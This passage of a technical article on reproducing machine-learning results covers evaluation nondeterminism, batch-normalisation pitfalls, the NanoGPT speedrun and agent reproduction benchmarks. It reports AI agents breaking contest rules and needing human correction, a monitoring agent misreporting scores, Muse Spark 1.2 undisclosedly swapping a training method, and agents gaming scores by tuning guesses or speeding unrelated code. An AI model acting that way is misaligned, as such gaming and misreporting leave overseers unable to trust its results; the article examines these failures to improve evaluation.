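Such variation can easily exceed a benchmark's tolerance. If a paper reports 50% on AIME, RECLAIM's default 5% rule accepts scores from 47.5% to 52.5%. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the agent has to solve exactly 15 problems to pass. A change of GPU alone might move the score by two or three problems.

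Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging many runs with random sampling or using FP32, which roughly doubles memory use and running time. Another remedy is to make the GPU add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this, but *LLM-42* (2026) reports that it reduced speed by 56% in one test. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the batch size and the shape of the computation. This suits a benchmark that runs everything on its own machines, but a team with different GPUs may still get different answers.

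### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a step inside many neural networks that keeps the numbers passing through them on a steady scale. For each value x, it computes

y = γ × (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β,

where m and v are a mean and a variance, γ and β are weights that the network learns, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode, m and v come from the current batch, so the output for one photograph depends on the photographs next to it. In evaluation mode, the network uses stored values of m and v, usually running averages from training. Each example's output is then independent of the others, and the batch size is a free choice again.

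A program that doesn't switch to evaluation mode will therefore give scores that vary with the batch size. Some researchers left evaluation mode off on purpose. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) notes that earlier image generators used batch statistics when producing images, and that their performance then changed drastically with the test batch size. The paper's solution was to run the generator on about a hundred batches of random input, store the overall mean and variance, and use those from then on.

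In evaluation mode, the stored running averages can lag behind the weights. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) found that these averages can be inaccurate enough to make validation results unstable. It discusses an alternative called PreciseBN, which recomputes the statistics from many training batches with the weights fixed.

### The LeWorldModel reproduction

A reproduction from August 2026 ran into most of these problems. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presented a small world model that learns from video frames. A world model is a network that predicts the result of an action, so that a planner can try out actions in the network before taking them. In TwoRoom, the paper's simplest test, a dot has to move through a two-room arena to a goal. The model reached about 87% of the goals, while the comparison methods reached 97% to 100%.

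In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reimplemented the model from its paper and released code. The four training runs cost about six dollars each, and all the evaluation ran on a laptop.

The first three runs seemed to fail, partly because of the data. The model sees only every fifth frame, so five actions take place between one frame and the next. The original code gives the model all five, but Singh's code gave it only one. The movement implied by that single action was off by a median of 25.6 units, when the dot typically moved about 13. Singh had also made the model's action input too narrow (two numbers instead of ten), skipped a standard rescaling of the pixels, and left the actions unscaled.

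The original handling of all four is in the public code but not in the configuration files. Singh had twice checked the reimplementation against those files and concluded that it matched. An agent that copies the published settings could make the same mistake.

Correcting the data handling reduced the training loss from 0.30 to about 0.015, but the validation loss was very high. Singh measured the same checkpoints in both training and evaluation modes and found that batch normalisation was the cause.

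| Loss on held-out data | Evaluation mode | Training mode | Evaluation mode, statistics recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data handling in Singh's code | 1.459 | 0.308 | 0.306 |
| Corrected data handling | 4.603 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

The correction cut the loss by a factor of 36, although the first column made the model look three times worse. The evaluation-mode loss was just as high on the training data (4.55), which ruled out the usual explanation that the model had memorized its training examples.

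The cause was a very small stored variance, about 0.00019 in the corrected model. Dividing by its square root multiplies any error in the stored mean by about 72, and squaring for the loss raises that factor to about 5,000. This matters only if the stored statistics are also out of date. In one run, a bug lowered the learning rate until the weights almost stopped changing, and the gap between the two modes disappeared. Singh's program saved the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so in that run it picked the epoch with the most up-to-date statistics.

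The repair reset the stored values and recomputed them from 100 to 200 training batches, without changing any weights. On a checkpoint whose statistics were already accurate, this changed the loss by less than 2%, which is good evidence that the procedure doesn't improve every model, but it also changed the outcome of seven of 50 planning attempts. The weights that Maes and colleagues released didn't need the repair, because their loss differed by only 9% between the modes.

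Singh also had trouble measuring how often the planner succeeded. The early tests used a simplified 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom. It looked almost the same to a person but differed so much from the model's training data that the model's plans did worse than random actions. Singh later switched to the real environment and checked the evaluation code by running the released weights, whose score was known. The first attempt gave 46% because the code supplied actions at the wrong scale. The next gave 84% (42 of 50), close enough to the published 87%.

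That figure used the released configuration, which allows 50 steps to reach the position the dot held 25 frames later in a recorded episode. The paper's appendix, as Singh quotes it, gave 150 steps and a goal 100 frames ahead, and the same weights scored 14% with those settings. The current version of the paper gives 50 and 25, so the older text was probably a mistake, but an agent working from it would have had little chance of reaching the target score.

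Much of the drop comes from the recorded data. No episode is longer than 101 frames, and an episode reaches that length only if the program that recorded it ran out of time. A goal 100 frames ahead is therefore nearly always the place where a failed attempt ended. Singh found this by looking at the episode lengths, after spending a day testing five other explanations.

The settings also changed which model came out on top:

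| Goals reached, 50 episodes each | 25 frames ahead, 50 steps | 100 frames ahead, 50 steps | 100 frames ahead, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's model before the data correction | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released weights | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 94% | 20% | 26% |

The model that ranked last on nearby goals was by far the best on distant ones. If one paper had reported only nearby goals and another only distant ones, ranking their results together would be meaningless.

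Singh's 94% isn't clearly better than the 84% of the released weights. The corrected model solved five episodes that the released weights failed, and failed none that they solved, but this difference is just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0625), and each of Singh's models came from a single training run. A strict tolerance can also reject a model for scoring too high. RECLAIM's 5% rule around 87% accepts 82.7% to 91.4%, so the released weights would pass and Singh's corrected model would fail. With only 50 episodes, as in the SemCoT example, even an exact copy of the original model would often fall outside the tolerance by chance.

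### A specification that a benchmark could publish

Two simple tests reveal most of these errors. One is to evaluate the same checkpoint at two batch sizes, with the examples in a different order each time, and check whether the scores differ by more than rounding error. The other is to run the paper's released weights through the evaluation code before testing any new model. The batch-size test wouldn't have caught Singh's stale statistics, because evaluation mode gives the same wrong answer at every batch size, but comparing the loss in evaluation mode with the loss in training mode would have.

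For the invented photograph classifier, and assuming its authors released their weights, the whole specification fits in a short table:

| Setting | Published value |
|---|---|
| Sources | Version 2 of the paper; one named version of the code |
| Split | A file listing every training, validation and test photograph |
| Preprocessing | Shorter side resized to 256 pixels, central 224 × 224 crop, listed values for rescaling pixels |
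| Checkpoint | The last one, in evaluation mode, with its stored normalisation statistics |
| Metric | Correct answers divided by 5,000, computed once at the end by a supplied script |
| Counting | Every test photograph exactly once; the script stops if the total isn't 5,000 |
| Validation batch size | Free; scores at sizes 1 and 64 may differ by at most two photographs |
| Number format | FP32 |
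| Runs | Mean of three training runs with different starting weights |
| Reference check | The three released checkpoints score 79.0%, 79.4% and 79.8% with the script |

A language-model benchmark would also have to state the context length, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and whether the average is per token or per text. A benchmark that uses a contrastive loss would have to specify a fixed list of comparison groups instead of leaving the batch size free. A benchmark for a planning task like TwoRoom would also have to state the starting positions, the goals and the step limit.

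## Contests that fix the measurement and leave the method free

Since 2024, the NanoGPT speedrun contest has let entrants change almost anything about the method, as long as they reach the same loss on the same text. It has produced nearly a hundred records, and most can be compared directly with the one before. Researchers have built tests for agents from the contest's records and rules, though the contest itself isn't a reproduction benchmark.

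### What the speedrun fixes

In the *Modded-NanoGPT* contest (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), entrants train a language model on eight H100 GPUs until its mean validation loss on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, is at most 3.28. The shortest training time wins. According to the contest's repository, the target comes from the programmer Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, which reached this loss in 45 minutes. By October 2025, the 41st record stood at 2.345 minutes.

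The loss is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading earlier tokens, and N is always the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation set. A loss of 3.28 is a perplexity of about 26.6. Since the formula is a single sum over a fixed list of tokens, entrants can choose any validation batch size.

They may also change the training batch size, the sequence length (how many tokens the model processes as one text) and the model's design. Record 21, for example, came from a smaller training batch. All three are parts of the method, and fixing them would favour methods that happened to suit the fixed values, because the best batch size for one model may be a poor one for another.

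Entrants may not change the underlying streams of training and validation tokens. Changing the validation tokens would change the test. If entrants could pick their own training text, someone could win by finding text that resembles the validation set, and we would learn little about how to train a model.

The rule also covers the tokenizer. Suppose a model's total loss on a text is 3,280 and the text has 1,000 tokens, so the mean is 3.28. A tokenizer that splits the same text into 1,250 tokens would lower the mean to 2.62, even if the model gave the whole text the same probability. In January 2025, one entrant reached 3.28 in 2.77 minutes with a new tokenizer, faster than any official record at the time. Its tokens were about as long as the old ones, so it didn't lower the mean this way. It was faster because its vocabulary was nearly half the size, which reduced the model's computation.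 Jordan and colleagues list the run as interesting but outside the rules. Excluding it is a little harsh, but it saves the organizers from deciding which tokenizers are fair.

### The loophole in the evaluation context

The rules allow evaluation at any sequence length, as long as the model remains a valid probability model of language. This means that the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, and the model can't have access to the token it is predicting. An entrant can therefore lower the loss without improving the training, by letting the model use more of the preceding text during validation. The contest's script stops the timer during validation, so the extra computation doesn't count toward the entrant's time.

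Entrants have used this freedom to change how the model runs during validation. Two record-setting entries from September 2025 let parts of the model look back over more text during validation, among other changes. A later entry cut the record from 67.8 to 67.56 seconds, and its only change was to block impossible continuations when the model was being tested.

Jordan and colleagues deliberately allow all this. The times remain comparable with each other because everyone may do it, but they are less comparable with Karpathy's 45 minutes because part of the improvement comes from testing the model differently. The guide to record submissions for a later OpenAI contest also permits any sequence length, but it limits the evaluation to ten minutes on eight H100s. That contest measures loss per byte of text instead of per token, which removes the arithmetic advantage of shorter tokens.

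The largest single improvement shows how far entries can depart from the starting method when the method is free. On October 28, 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. Earlier entrants had left the computers' CPUs mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

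The hints help most with passages that recur on the web, such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*. On a handful of these, a model without hints had losses of 3.4 to 4.6, and Brunborg's had 0.03 to 0.19. A few very low losses leave room for much higher ones elsewhere. If a fifth of the tokens had a loss of 0.5, the others could average

(3.28 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8 ≈ 3.98

and the entry would still reach the target. So 6.7 seconds is a fair answer to the contest's question, but it's not the time in which a neural network alone learns as much as GPT-2 Small. Whether that matters depends on what a reader wants to know. A lookup table is a perfectly good part of a language model if the goal is to predict web text.

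### Ruling out lucky runs

Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different losses. An entrant could therefore train for a little too short a time, repeat the run until one happened to reach 3.28, and submit that. To prevent this, each submission must include enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the mean loss is at most 3.28. For n runs with mean loss m and standard deviation s, the usual test computes

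t = (3.28 − m) / (s / √n).

Suppose ten runs average 3.279 with a standard deviation of 0.0013. Then t is 2.43 and p is about 0.02, so the entry fails. With 15 runs and the same mean and spread, t would be 2.98 and p would be about 0.005, so the entry would pass. An entrant close to the limit can either do more runs or accept a slightly longer training time.

This standard is far stricter than the tolerances in reproduction benchmarks. RECLAIM's default 5% tolerance would accept any loss from 3.12 to 3.44, while the speedrun can distinguish 3.281 from 3.280 because each run is short enough to repeat many times. Most papers' experiments are too long for that.

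Jordan and colleagues waived the test for entries that only make the code run faster, because in theory these can't affect the loss. The holder of the 24th record ran the statistics anyway and found that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had an average loss of 3.281.

The likely cause was Jordan's rerun of record 21, which used newer software and also changed some constants for storing part of the model in an 8-bit number format. Jordan had expected a tiny improvement. The next four records inherited the change, and their authors had no reason to test for it. Jordan let the records stand because undoing the change would probably have fixed them, and record 26 brought the loss back below the target. The episode is a good argument against such waivers, at least when a test takes only a few minutes of computing.

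Every entrant also tunes against the same public validation tokens, so the test can't rule out that, after dozens of records, some of the tricks work only on that text or only for very small models. To address this, Jordan and colleagues trained a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, using the contest's method of October 18, 2024. It matched the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a separate test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. This is decent evidence for the early records, but it doesn't cover the later ones.

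### Timing record 21 again

In February 2025, the organizers changed how they timed the runs. Until then, they did not time the first ten training steps, so that the GPUs could warm up. Now the GPUs warm up on dummy data and timing starts at the first real step, which adds 0.85 seconds to the measured time. The organizers also banned a software setting that saved about three seconds of training but needed about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

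Together these changes should add about 3.85 seconds. The organizers reran record 21 under the new rules, and *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that the time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, or by 3.84 seconds. In May they timed it again with the latest version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training.

| Date in 2025 | Entry | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | Record 21, original timing | 2.933 |
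| February 1 | Record 21, new rules | 2.997 |
| May 24 | Record 21, new rules and newer PyTorch | 3.014 |
| May 24 | Record 22 | 2.990 |
| May 25 | Record 23 | 2.979 |
| May 30 | Record 24 | 2.966 |
| July 13 | Record 25 | 2.896 |

Without the new timings, records 22 to 24 would have looked slower than record 21, although each made the training faster. The correction was easy because the organizers had the complete code for record 21 and a run took three minutes. Organizers who change a benchmark's judge or time limit can likewise re-evaluate old submissions if they have kept them. But the fp8 mistake during the May rerun shows the risk of changing more than one thing at a time.

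### A track for optimizers alone

When entrants can change any part of the method, it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. The contest's best-known invention is Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights). In October 2024, Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Later entrants kept Muon while changing nearly everything else, so the records don't show how a modern model would do with AdamW, the standard optimizer that Muon replaced. *modded nanogpt remixed*, a project based on the contest's code, raises this problem and notes that the best recorded time with AdamW is still about 31 minutes.

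The contest's optimizer track handles this by fixing the model's architecture, the data and the batch size. Entrants may change only the optimizer, the starting weights and a few related settings, such as how the size of the updates changes during training. The winner is the entry that reaches 3.28 in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. The batch size must be fixed because a larger batch makes more progress per step. The main contest doesn't need this rule because it measures time, and a larger batch makes each step take longer.

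Fewer steps don't always mean less time. An optimizer that needed 10% fewer steps but made each one 20% slower would take 8% longer overall (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), so it would win on this track and lose in the main contest. A result from one therefore can't be used as a result for the other, even though both use the same target loss.

### Asking agents to reproduce each record

The speedrun's history can also serve as a set of reproduction tasks, because each record has working code, a time and a description of what changed. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) uses the first 21 records. The agent receives the code for one record and has to reproduce the speed-up of the next. The benchmark leaves out record 7, which was only a PyTorch upgrade, so there are 19 tasks.

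The score for a task is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

(time before − agent's time) / (time before − human record's time).

If the old record is 5.0 minutes, the new one is 4.0 and the agent gets 4.6, the score is 0.4 / 1.0 = 40%. An agent that beats the new record scores more than 100%, and one that makes the code slower gets a negative score. Zhao, Magka and colleagues reran the human records on their own machines, so all three times in the formula come from the same hardware. The rerun times were almost the same as those in the contest.

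The benchmark score is the plain average over the tasks, so a second counts for far more on some tasks than on others. Going by the contest's times, record 2 saved 13.6 minutes and record 21 saved 3.5 seconds. An agent that is one second slower loses about 0.1 percentage points on the first task and 28 on the last. Ordinary timing variation could change the score for record 21 considerably.

There are three kinds of hint: pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a plain-text description, and a miniature paper about the change. The agent may get one, a combination or none. The task is close to reimplementing a published method when the agent gets the miniature paper. If it gets no hint, it has to find its own improvement, and matching the record's time is no longer a reproduction.

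Even the hinted tasks don't guarantee that an agent reproduces the method, because the score depends only on time. An agent told to add a new optimizer could ignore the hint, speed up some other part of the code and still get credit. Zhao, Magka and colleagues therefore also compared the agents' code with the code from the human record.

The 2025 tests used DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in several harnesses that write many versions of the code and run each one. The agents struggled to match the next record even with detailed hints. These models are long out of date, but running the benchmark on current models wouldn't show much, since all 21 records have been public since early 2025 and their code is probably in the training data.

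### Agents in the contest itself

Agents that try to set new records face less of this problem, because nobody has published the answer yet. In May 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, work on the optimizer track for about two weeks. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), they did about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 hours of H200 GPU time. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

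The agents were not fully autonomous. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was doing, but also when agents broke the speedrun's rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart. Prime Intellect doesn't say in the article which rules they broke or how often, so it's hard to know how many of the improvements would have been invalid without supervision. If an agent enlarged the batch and nobody noticed, for example, it would appear to have found a better optimizer. The agents also misread the goal at first, and someone had to tell them to keep improving on each new record after they had beaten the reference of 3,500 steps.

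The agents also did not compete with people on equal terms, since they could read everything the other entrants published. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the archive of the runs, lists the best public record at the start as 3,225 steps. People kept improving that record while the agents worked, and Claude's final entry relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human entrant had released and that Claude found only after a restart. In a separate session where every idea had to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The 60-step lead over the human record is real, but people developed much of the method behind it.

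The scorekeeping was also unreliable. Prime Intellect used another Claude agent to monitor progress, and at one point it listed 2,950 steps for Claude and 3,027 for Codex, although Codex had reached 2,949. The monitor had left out that run because Codex hadn't yet saved it to the shared repository, but it counted Claude's unsaved runs.

A larger experiment followed, with 153 runs by 18 models. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best run and uses the same kind of formula as the 2025 benchmark. The baseline is 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600, so Claude Fable 5, with 2,726 steps, closed

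(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 81.7%

of the gap. These are some of the results as they stood in August 2026:

| Model and harness | Fewest steps | Gap closed | Days of agent time | Fewest steps after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 | 3,010 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 | 3,045 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 | 3,125 |
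| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 | 3,135 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 | 3,180 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 | 3,120 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 | 3,234 |

Every agent had to reach the same loss, but they had different amounts of time. Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead of Opus 5 after working three times as long, but after 24 hours Fable 5's lead was only 35 steps. Sonnet 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 at 24 hours but ended up well behind, having worked a day less. The 24-hour column is better for comparing models, though it shows less about what they can eventually achieve.

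GPT-5.5 appears in both experiments with the same harness and reasoning setting. Its May result of 2,950 steps would close 49% of the gap on this scale, but it closed 8% in the later experiment. In May it had far more time, people to correct it, and a notebook of results from earlier sessions, including Claude's.

The percentages also depend on the human record, which keeps changing. Against May's record of 2,990 steps, Fable 5 would have closed 188% of the gap. The number of steps is safer to quote because a new record doesn't change it.

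Other developers run the speedrun on different hardware and for different lengths of time. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that its runs each had eight H200s for up to eight days, while OpenAI has reported testing a model on the main contest with one H100 for less than a day. Both could truthfully call their results NanoGPT speedrun scores.

### MLPerf's two divisions

Hardware companies faced the same choice between a fixed and a free method some years earlier. MLPerf, a set of speed tests that began in 2018, includes contests to train a model to a given quality in the least time. Chip makers wanted to compare machines, which is impossible if one company trains an easier model. But requiring everyone to train the same model in the same way would shut out better methods.

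MLPerf holds two contests with the same data and quality target. In the closed division, entrants must use the same model and essentially the same training procedure as a reference program. They may adjust the batch size and certain other hyperparameters, because batch sizes that suit eight chips are inefficient on thousands. Differences in training time then come mainly from the hardware and its software. In the open division, entrants may change the model and the training procedure, and MLPerf publishes those results separately.

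Entrants in MLPerf's closed division can choose their batch size, which could have allowed unapproved changes to the method to go unnoticed. MLPerf checks for such changes by measuring how much training the reference program needs at several batch sizes. An entry fails the check if it reaches the target with significantly less training than the reference needs at the same batch size, because it has probably changed more than the rules allow.

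The speedrun's main contest resembles MLPerf's open division. Its optimizer track is as strict as the closed division, but it lets the optimizer vary, whereas the closed division holds the optimizer nearly fixed and lets the machine vary. A reproduction benchmark needs closed-division rules for both the method and the measurement. If Muse Spark 1.2 had disclosed that it swapped the training method in RECLAIM, its attempt could have been a legitimate open-division entry, but it still would not have been a reproduction.

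## When a paper's stated values conflict with a standard protocol

A reproduction benchmark can require agents to follow a paper's method and measurement, but this isn't always possible or desirable. The paper may omit a value, such as the length of training, or its released code may use a different value from the one in the paper. The stated batch size may not fit on the agent's GPU. The paper's protocol may also be flawed, for example if it selects the best checkpoint by its score on the test set.

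Replacing a paper's stated learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights) with a common default turns the run into a different experiment. The default is a sensible guess only when the paper doesn't give a learning rate.

### Values the paper leaves out

Authors write for colleagues who know the field, so they leave out much of what an agent needs. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this "tacit knowledge" into three kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins. Relational knowledge concerns how a method builds on earlier work, and an agent can often find it in the code of cited papers. Somatic knowledge comes from practice, which for an agent means running the code and judging from the logs whether training looks right. Collective knowledge is a field's conventions, such as its usual way of preparing data, which become visible only across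 many implementations.

Their agent, PaperRepro, tries to recover all three. Several language models rank the cited papers by relevance, and the agent decides which parts it can reuse from those papers' code, which it must adapt and which it must write. It then runs and repairs the program, and looks for practices shared by groups of similar papers. On 40 test papers, its results differed from those of the official code by 10.04% on average. This figure can't be compared with AutoReproduce's gaps, which came from fewer papers.

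By this definition, a decision is tacit if an agent can't make it from the paper alone but can once it has related papers, their code and the logs from running them. That leaves out decisions that nobody else's code would reveal. If a paper's authors stopped training after 137 passes because of a deadline, only they can supply the number. The authors' addenda in PaperBench fill such gaps better, but they depend on the authors' cooperation. An agent's success with an addendum also doesn't show that the published paper was complete.

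PaperRepro's repair step has a different weakness. It shows the agent how far its result is from the paper's, so the agent can keep changing the missing values until the gap closes. Suppose 20% of plausible guesses give a number within tolerance, whether or not the authors used them. An agent that tries ten independent guesses will then find at least one match with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

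Such a match is weak evidence that the guess was right. It would be safer to settle missing values using related code or validation data before comparing any results with the target.

*ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's guesses easier to check. Before writing any code, the agent draws up a "contract" that lists the paper's requirements and the passage each one comes from. The contract also includes evidence from related repositories about details the paper leaves implicit, such as what "standard" data augmentation means for a certain dataset. The agent then writes the program file by file, recording which requirements each file meets and which choices it had to infer. A review marks each requirement as passed, missing, in the wrong place or inconsistent with the paper, and the agent repairs the affected files.

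With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReproAgent scored 73.7 on PaperBench Code-Dev, against 73.5 for DeepCode, an earlier system. Hu and colleagues ran ReproAgent only once per paper, so the two are effectively tied. Code-Dev also grades only the code. ReproAgent's record of the choices it inferred may be more useful than its score. If the final number is wrong and the record shows that the agent guessed the number of training passes, a person knows to check that guess first.

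### Papers and code that disagree

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, taken from complaints on GitHub and reports of attempts to reproduce papers. It adds another 543 discrepancies, most of which GPT-5 planted. In one example, the paper describes two values that rescale and shift the output of a network's layer, but doesn't mention that the code first squeezes both values into the range from 0 to 1.

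In 55% of the real cases, the code does something different from what the paper describes. In the others, the code contains an important step that the paper leaves out, or lacks a step that the paper includes.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models the papers and code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). Models had the most trouble with steps in the code that the paper left out, probably because all code contains details that nobody expects a paper to mention, and the model has to decide which of them matter.

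For 20 of the papers, the researchers also checked the models' unexpected answers by hand. Many were right, which brought the total to 129 discrepancies, more than six per paper. The average paper probably has fewer, because these papers were in the dataset for having at least one known or planted discrepancy. Of the discrepancies GPT-5 reported, 88% were real, but it found 51% of the 129, so an agent that reports no conflicts may have missed several.

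Baumgärtner and Gurevych's dataset leaves out conflicts that a user can resolve by changing a default in the code, such as a learning rate that differs from the paper's. An agent that runs the code with its defaults would still train with the wrong value. For seven of RECLAIM's 100 papers, Salunkhe and colleagues found that a released configuration file or model card (a description published with the weights) gives a different setting from the paper. In 38 of the 400 attempts, the agent's main mistake was to measure the wrong released artifact, and the stronger agents made this mistake at least as often as the weaker ones. Conflicting settings may explain some of these cases.

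Some version of a paper's code produced the printed number, which is a reason to follow the code, but released code can be wrong or out of date. In the LayerNorm Scaling paper, the released code never switched on the method that the paper was about. RECLAIM's results mildly support following the code. Of the 73 successful attempts, 58 (79%) ran the authors' own main script, compared with 160 of the 299 classified failures (54%). Some of this difference arises because papers without code are harder to reproduce and have no such script to run.

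If the experiment takes little compute, an agent can try both values. If only the code's value gives the target result, the paper probably misdescribes the experiment. If only the printed value does, the code probably changed after publication. If both work, the setting makes little difference in this experiment, and if neither does, the error is elsewhere. An agent that runs only one version can't tell these cases apart.

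The benchmark's builders can make the same kind of mistake when they write down a target. RECLAIM's grading rules only partly allow for this. If the target is wrong and the agent reproduces the result that should have been the target, the attempt can score 6, a "partial" success. Keeping targets fixed during grading stops agents from excusing failures by disputing the target, but it also means that an agent that correctly spots the benchmark's error still doesn't pass.

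### Values the hardware cannot run

Paper authors rarely used the same machines as the agent. RECLAIM's computers have ARM processors, and some software packages have no ready-made version for them. On one paper, DeepSeek-V4-Flash built such a package from source code. When the authors' scoring program then ran out of memory, the agent rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. On another paper, the agent replaced a package without checking that the replacement would give the same result, and the auditor disqualified the attempt.

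Sometimes no equivalent substitute exists. In the ICML 2026 reproduction challenge, Hugging Face accepted a toy version of an experiment only if the real one was unavailable or infeasible, and participants had to label it as a toy version and explain what prevented them from running the real one.

Limited GPU memory is a common obstacle to using a paper's stated values. Suppose a paper gives a training batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.4, but the agent's GPU can hold only 128 examples. The agent has two obvious options, but there is often a better solution.

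One is gradient accumulation. For each batch of 128, the program computes the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. It averages eight of these gradients before it updates the weights once, still with a learning rate of 0.4:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8.

If the loss is a plain average over examples, g equals the gradient of the full batch, apart from rounding, and the effective batch size stays at 1,024. Forgetting to divide by 8 is an easy mistake, and with plain gradient descent it has the same effect as using a learning rate of 3.2.

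The other option is to update the weights after every 128 examples and reduce the learning rate in proportion:

0.4 × 128 / 1,024 = 0.05.

Eight updates at a learning rate of 0.05 move the weights about as far as one update at 0.4 if the gradient hardly changes along the way. How much the gradient changes depends on how sharply the loss curves. For a model with a single weight w and a loss of ½aw², where a is the curvature, the gradient is aw. One update at 0.4 therefore multiplies w by 1 − 0.4a, while eight updates at 0.05 multiply it by (1 − 0.05a)⁸.

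| Curvature a | One update at 0.4 | Eight updates at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.430 |
| 6 | −1.400 | 0.058 |

The two options give similar results on a gentle curve. On the steepest curve, the large update overshoots and leaves w further from its best value of 0, while the small updates bring it close. Training could therefore succeed with the scaled rate where it would fail with the paper's actual settings.

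The options also differ in what they preserve:

| | Paper | Eight accumulation steps | Scaled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per update | 1,024 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Updates per 1,024,000 examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Examples covered by the last ten updates | 10,240 | 10,240 | 1,280 |
| Examples normalised together | Up to 1,024 | 128 | 128 |

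The number of updates matters because many training schedules count them. If the paper raises the learning rate gradually over the first 500 updates, the scaled version needs 4,000 updates to cover the same data. The row about the last ten updates matters for optimizers with momentum, which blend each update with recent ones. Optimizers such as Adam, which adjust for the size of the gradient, may also need a different scaling rule. Accumulation is nearly always the better choice for a reproduction because it avoids all these problems, and scaling the rate saves no significant computing time, since both options process each example once.

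Batch normalisation breaks the equivalence because it still computes its mean and variance from each small batch separately. For independent values with standard deviation σ, the typical error in the mean is σ/√n, which is 0.031σ for 1,024 examples and 0.088σ for 128, so normalisation is almost three times as noisy with batches of 128.

Accumulation also changes the stored averages that the network later uses in evaluation mode. If each pass keeps 90% of the old average, 90% remains after the paper's single pass, but only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% after eight passes. The stored values then follow the weights more closely, which could hide or reduce the kind of problem Singh found in the LeWorldModel reproduction.

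A reported batch size of 1,024 may not mean that the network normalised 1,024 examples together. If the original run used eight GPUs with 128 examples each, and each GPU computed its own statistics, eight accumulation steps of 128 would match that setup well. If the GPUs shared their statistics, accumulation wouldn't match it. The paper needs to report the number of GPUs and whether they shared statistics, and an apparent hardware problem can turn out to be the omission of these details. Contrastive losses pose a similar problem because each image has only 127 wrong captions in a batch of 128, instead of 1,023 in the full batch.

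### Protocols that are flawed

The simplest example of a flawed protocol is choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set. Suppose twenty checkpoints of the invented photograph classifier all have a true accuracy of 79%. On 5,000 photographs, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.58 percentage points due to chance. If the twenty measurements were independent, the highest would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so the paper would report roughly 80.1%. Checkpoints from one run misclassify many of the same photographs, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it can still be as large as the improvement a paper reports.

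Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, had to deal with such protocols before they could test any agents. Their test set, Agent4Sci, asks agents to improve on the best published models in 20 scientific benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers first reproduced the published baseline, with Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant and two people checking the result. They also created clean splits and kept the test data away from the agents. They report that six baselines moved by more than the usual variation between runs:

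| Benchmark and metric | Paper | Reproduced | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarbonGlobe, error (lower is better) | 0.571 | 0.604 | Checkpoint choice on validation data instead of test data; 10% less training data |
| LITHOS, F1 | 43.20 | 42.20 | One fold of the data instead of two; 17% of it held out for choosing checkpoints |
| MassSpecGym, share of correct top answers | 14.64 | 16.14 | Checkpoint choice by correct answers instead of by loss |
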